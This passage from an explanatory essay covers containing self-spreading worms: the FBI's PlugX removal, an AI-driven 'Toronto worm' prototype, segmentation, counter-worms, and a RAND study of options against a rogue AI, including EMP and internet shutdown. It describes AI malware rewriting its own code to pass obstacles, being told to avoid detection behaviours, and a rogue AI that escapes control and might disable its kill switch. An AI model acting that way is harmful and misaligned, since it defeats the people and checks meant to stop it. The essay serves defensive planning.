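PlugX also had a command that made it delete itself. French police had taken control of the infrastructure by July 2024, according to Courthouse News, and shared a removal method with other countries through Europol, the EU's police agency (Security Affairs). The FBI tested the command and confirmed that it did not disturb legitimate programs or collect the contents of files. A federal court in Pennsylvania then issued nine warrants, the first in August 2024, and the FBI removed the worm from about 4,258 computers and networks in the United States. According to TechTarget, the FBI told the owners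 only afterwards, through their internet providers, because a warning might have led the hackers to change the malware.

The command could not clean USB drives, so an infected drive could reinfect the same computer. It also missed machines that never went online and variants that reported to other control servers, several of which Aimé and Meslay knew about. The last warrant expired on 3 January 2025, and the FBI would have needed a new warrant to clean any U.S. computer infected after that.

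Containment is harder when the operators are still active. The Justice Department's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet Used by People's Republic of China* describes a botnet of more than 200,000 devices whose operators tried and failed to stop the FBI from disrupting it. A better-prepared group might have moved the devices to new servers in time.

### A worm with no server to seize

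The Toronto worm has no central server, so police would have nothing to take over. Even a channel connecting all the copies may not help defenders remove the worm. Conficker accepted only updates digitally signed by its makers, so researchers running its sinkhole could count the infected machines but couldn't send them a removal program that the worm would accept. The maker of an AI-driven worm could use the same precaution.

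A kill switch in the code might still work if every copy ran the same check. This is less certain with an AI-driven worm, since the Toronto prototype sometimes rewrote parts of its own code to get past an obstacle. To guard against accidents, the researchers added launch attestation, which was meant to stop the worm from starting outside their laboratory. A program with launch attestation starts only if it receives a signal, so a broken connection also stops it. This makes it safer than WannaCry, which kept running unless it received a signal, but a criminal has no reason to include launch attestation.

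Defenders would have to look for the worm's activity on each network. Guan and colleagues list several signs that their prototype left, such as new login keys on machines and the same stolen password appearing on one computer after another. A network owner could also plant false passwords and raise an alarm when anyone tried to use them. These methods depend on how the worm behaves, and a criminal could instruct the model to avoid the behavior they detect.

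The worm's need for graphics processors is a more durable weakness, since infected machines without one depend on those that have one. Suppose the worm has a reproduction number of 3 and spreads only as fast as its computing power allows. If owners cleaned just over two-thirds of the infected machines that run the model, the reproduction number would fall below 1, and the outbreak would shrink even with thousands of other machines still infected. Machines with these processors are also easier to find than forgotten printers, because the processors are expensive and companies often track their use.

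That reasoning fails if the worm has more computing power than it needs. With three times as much, it could lose two-thirds of its processors and not slow down. It could also capture replacements, or use stolen accounts with AI companies. Guan and colleagues expect the advantage to shrink because more and more consumer devices can run language models. It still makes sense to clean the machines with processors first, but an assessor shouldn't count on that to end an outbreak.

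### Dividing networks before an outbreak

Dividing a network into segments limits a worm's spread, whatever weakness the worm exploits. Suppose a company has 300 vulnerable machines in one open network, where a worm with a high reproduction number could eventually reach nearly all of them. If the company divides them into ten segments of 30, and each infected segment infects 0.5 others on average, an outbreak that starts in one segment reaches about two segments on average, including the first, or 60 machines.

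The barriers have to allow some traffic, or the company can't work. A worm with a valid password can use the permitted connections, so Guan and colleagues also recommend zero-trust systems, in which a machine must prove its identity for every request. USB worms such as PlugX and Stuxnet can reach even a disconnected network if an employee carries in an infected drive. Segmenting a large company's network also takes months of planning, so it helps very little if the work starts after the worm arrives. Home users are unlikely to segment their networks at all.

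### Sending a second worm after the first

If owners won't clean their infected machines, someone could release a second worm to do it for them. In August 2003, a worm called Welchia removed an earlier one, Blaster, and tried to install Microsoft's patch. It searched for new machines so aggressively that it overloaded networks, including one used by the US Navy and Marine Corps. Its unknown maker had set it to expire at the start of 2004. In 2016, another anonymous programmer released Hajime, which closed the entry points that Mirai used on cameras and routers. Restarting a device undid the protection, and Hajime's maker could still send the devices new commands.

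The case for such a worm is strongest for devices that nobody else will clean, like cheap TV boxes. But a program that changes millions of unfamiliar devices will damage some of them. If it broke one in 1,000 devices on a botnet of two million, the size of Kimwolf, 2,000 would stop working, and nobody could rule out that someone's health depends on one of them. Breaking into a computer without permission is also a crime in many countries, even if the intruder means well.

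The PlugX operation avoided much of this. With court approval, the FBI sent one tested command to machines in the United States that were already contacting the server. A second worm would have to find and enter machines by itself, and it would not stop at a border. Governments could reasonably accept operations like the PlugX one and still reject releasing a second worm.

The second worm might look more attractive if the first were a rogue AI, a system that acts outside human control in ways nobody intended. Vermeer (2025) considers two versions in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a study for the American research organisation RAND. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves widely and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs. A "hunter/killer AI" would find and remove the rogue AI.

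Vermeer thinks the second tool could have an important advantage, because its operators could give it whole data centres while the rogue AI would have to steal its processors. But it would need to be independent enough to beat a capable opponent while staying under human control. He warns that these requirements may be incompatible, so defenders could end up with two programs they can't control. A kill switch would let people stop the vermin after the crisis, but the rogue AI might find the switch and use it first.

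### Drastic options against a rogue AI

Vermeer also examines the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion in space and a shutdown of the global internet. In the study's scenario, an AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat. Vermeer chose options that the United States might carry out alone and at short notice.

The electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion can create high voltages in wires and destroy the electronics attached to them. But each explosion produces a strong enough pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions, with pauses between them while the atmosphere recovered. A windowless metal building can reduce the field inside to a tenth of its outside strength, and many data centres may be similarly protected. The pulse might therefore leave the AI's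 computers working but destroy the power grid that people need. Other nuclear states could also mistake the explosions for the start of a war. Vermeer concludes that using nuclear pulses against an AI may not be viable.

The study considers three ways to shut down the internet:

| Method | What would have to happen | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the routes that networks announce to one another | Nearly all the largest network companies, many of them outside the United States, act at once | The AI might set up other routes through smaller networks |
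| Disable the directory that turns web names into numerical addresses | All 12 organisations that run its top-level servers stop, nine of them American | Stored copies keep working for about a day, and an AI can use the numbers directly |
| Disconnect cables and exchange points | Workers cut connections at hundreds of sites around the world | Private links, satellites and lines within countries would remain |

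The second method is the most practical for the United States, because all but three of the organisations are there; the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. It may also be the least useful, since the directory exists mainly for people's convenience. Physical disconnection would be harder for an AI to get around. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and the main groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt most traffic, though Vermeer thinks nobody could cut every connection in time.

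He does not estimate the cost of a shutdown, but expects massive economic harm and serious harm to people's wellbeing, because payments, emergency services and factory controls all depend on the internet. None of the three methods would remove the AI from any computer, so people would still have to clean the computers and organise that work without the internet.

Vermeer concludes that existing tools probably wouldn't work against a rogue AI that had already spread worldwide. He considers AI tools more promising than the other options, but highly speculative. Since no good remedy exists, he argues that prevention matters most. He also argues that governments should plan and coordinate before a crisis, because acting alone at short notice is risky and unlikely to be enough.

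The pessimism applies to a far more capable opponent than the Toronto worm. The study also leaves out local measures such as segmentation and cutting the power to a data centre. Vermeer thinks these would probably be better than a nuclear pulse if people knew which machines to target, but they might not know. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US security officials during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A key need for the international response was to work out who or what was responsible. A government that mistakenly blamed a foreign state could lose that state's help in switching off data centres there.
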